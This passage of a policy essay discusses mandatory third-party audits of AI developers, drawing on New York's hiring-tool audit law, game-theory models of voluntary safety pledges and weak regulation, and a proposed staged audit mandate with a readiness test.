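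Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had an incentive to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) provides better evidence on enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may be lawful, but the size of the gap suggests that the department's enforcement was not careful. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but it received only two in two years, and job applicants often can't know that a tool rejected them.

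The main problem was probably weak enforcement rather than small fines. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but each day can count separately, so a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000. Few employers would worry about that if the city rarely looked for violations. In terms of the invented example, the penalty was reasonably large but *q* was close to zero.

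For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or studied the new auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors. Lobbying had also narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies thought theirs was exempt. The interviews help explain the missing reports, though they can't show how common each problem was.

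Mandatory audits for frontier developers should avoid some of these problems. Regulators know who the leading developers are, and a law can define its scope by facts such as computing power or revenue, which give developers less room to exempt themselves. Auditors will still have difficulty getting access unless the law gives them a right to it. Public money would be well spent on a few investigators who check for missing audits without waiting for complaints.

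### When a broken pledge has a price

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) examine a compromise between pledges and mandates in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, but signatories who break it face a sanction.

In the underlying model, two developers race for a prize, such as control of a new market. A careful developer moves at speed 1. A careless one moves faster, at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that costs it everything. When the prize is much larger than the cost of taking care, two conditions matter:

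- Developers as a group do better by being careful if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
- Careful behaviour spreads without any regulation only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group gain from caution when the risk of disaster is above about 33%. But caution spreads by itself only when the risk is above about 78%. Between those levels, each developer cuts corners to avoid losing the race, although all would be better off if nobody did.

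Sanctioning every careless developer would solve this problem, but it would also slow development when the risk is below 33% and the group gains from speed, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They find that sanctionable voluntary agreements produce good outcomes across the short races they study. Developers can bind one another to act safely when caution is worthwhile and otherwise move quickly.

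The accord includes the pledge but no sanction for breaking it. If OpenAI's assessors get less access than Altman promised, OpenAI may get bad publicity, but the accord doesn't impose a fine or delay its next model. A government could move closer to Han and colleagues' design by making developers publish precise commitments and penalising those that break them. Someone would have to detect violations, and public funding could pay for that.

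The model is too favourable to voluntary agreements for the most dangerous systems. Its measure of outcomes is what developers earn, so a 30% risk of disaster can look acceptable if speed brings enough profit. As in Bova and colleagues' model, over-regulation matters less once harm to everyone else is included. Real developers may also refuse to sign, or sign only promises too vague for anyone to prove they were broken.

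### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how a mandate can backfire even if every firm obeys it. In their model, a developer builds a general AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two negotiate beforehand how to share the revenue. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the specialist alone or for both firms.

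If the rule applies only to the specialist and is weak, the developer can shift some of its own safety work onto the specialist. An invented illustration shows the mechanism:

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety supplied by the developer | 50 | 30 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 20 | 30 |
| **Safety of the finished product** | **70** | **60** |

Without the rule, the specialist would add 20 whatever the developer did, so if the developer cut its contribution to 30, the product would reach only 50. The rule makes the specialist add another 10. The developer can now save money knowing the specialist will make up part of the difference, and the product ends up less safe than before.

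This backfire doesn't occur in Tsoy's model. Its deployers already make up whatever safety work the developer leaves out until they reach their own target, so a rule that requires less than that target changes nothing. Which model fits better depends on whether a deployer such as a hospital or bank can replace the developer's safety work. It can probably add examples of how a chatbot should answer its customers, but it can't easily remove a dangerous ability from the underlying AI model. Laufer and colleagues' warning therefore seems more relevant to serious risks.

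Their second result supports mandates. A well-chosen standard that covers both firms can leave both better off, because it lets each rely on the other to invest. Suppose that $10 million of safety work by either firm raises their joint revenue by $16 million, which they split equally. Neither would do the work alone, since it would spend $10 million to get back $8 million. If a rule requires both to do it, each spends $10 million and gets back $16 million.

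This could explain why a company might support a mandate to do something it wouldn't do voluntarily. But Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for firms that break the rule, and they model safety rather than audits. An audit that developers could pass without improving anything would raise everyone's costs and bring no such gain.

The model also gives reason to doubt laws like New York's, which place the main duty on the company using a tool and none on its supplier. Illinois's law on frontier AI puts the duty on the developer, which controls most of the evidence and much of the safety work.

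### The risk of fixing poor tests in law

The best reason to delay mandatory audits is that current tests are poor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators agree that current evaluations can't ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as evaluators move from testing single models to testing systems of several AI agents.

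If a legislature required today's tests, dangerous models could pass them and gain official approval. New York's law has a mild form of this problem. An auditor who applies its formula correctly has done what the city requires, even though the formula measures one kind of bias and omits others, such as discrimination against disabled applicants.

Waiting to make access mandatory also has a drawback. Voluntary access depends on the developer's goodwill, so the least willing companies get the least scrutiny. Even willing companies negotiate terms that suit them, as OpenAI did in November. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. That pressure would be weaker if the law guaranteed access.

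A government can require audits without prescribing a poor test if it defines the auditor's access in law and leaves the choice of tests to the auditor. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported its incidents and followed its release procedure. The FRONTIER Act goes too far in one respect, because it would have auditors judge whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low before they have reliable ways to measure it. A narrower first audit, with a clear statement of what it can't establish, would be easier to defend.

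### Funding first, then a fixed date

A staged mandate would combine the designs. The government would pass the whole law at the start, fund the missing tools and auditors, publish a test of whether the system was ready, and begin compulsory audits on a set date. It might look like this:

| Stage | What the government does | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Funds auditor training, secure testing tools and trial audits | Publish safety plans and may volunteer for trial audits |
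| Six months before the start | Publishes the results of the readiness test | Prepare records and staff |
| Year 3 | Enforces an audit of records, procedures and company claims | Undergo an annual audit |
| Year 5 | Adds technical tests that have proved reliable | Undergo the fuller audit |

California and Illinois have created something similar by accident. California must publish its criteria for IVOs in May 2027 and should have its registry ready by that December, just before the first year of compulsory audits in Illinois. A developer might hire a California-designated auditor to do the audit that Illinois requires. But a long list of registered auditors wouldn't prove that they could find serious faults.

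A readiness test should therefore measure performance. Auditors could examine a model with planted faults, and the government could publish how many they found. Two teams could separately audit the same system to see whether they reach the same conclusions. The government could also check that enough auditors would remain to cover every developer if one audit firm lost its licence, and that a secure testing tool works on a full-sized commercial model.

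If the audit mandate began only once the secure testing tool was ready, developers would have a reason to stall. The tool would cut the hypothetical developer's net loss from an audit from $5 million to $3 million, but the developer could avoid even that loss by refusing to help test the tool, which would delay the mandate.

The incentive reverses if the date is fixed and the developer believes it will hold. The developer will then have to accept an audit with or without the tool, so helping to finish the tool saves the developer $2 million. EU lawmakers chose fixed dates for similar reasons when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

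Developers might still stall to delay the later, fuller audit. Suppose the first audit costs a developer $5 million a year and the fuller one costs $7 million. The developer would save $2 million for each year the technical tests remained "unready". To prevent this, the government could fix the date of the second stage too and use the readiness test only to decide which technical tests to include. If none were good enough, it could charge each developer at least $2 million a year to fund better ones, so that developers would no longer save money by delaying.

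The government should also avoid readiness criteria that developers can prevent from being met. It can build a model with planted faults and count qualified auditors without developers' help. But it can't test a secure tool on a commercial model unless a developer provides the model, so the law should require each developer to take part in trials of government-funded tools.

Officials may also want to delay the mandate. A government that had lost interest in it could cut the budget for training auditors, announce that there were too few of them and postpone the start. An independent body should run the readiness test and publish the results, including how much of the promised funding the government had spent. Any postponement should require a new legislative vote, so that a minister couldn't create the shortage and use it as an excuse.
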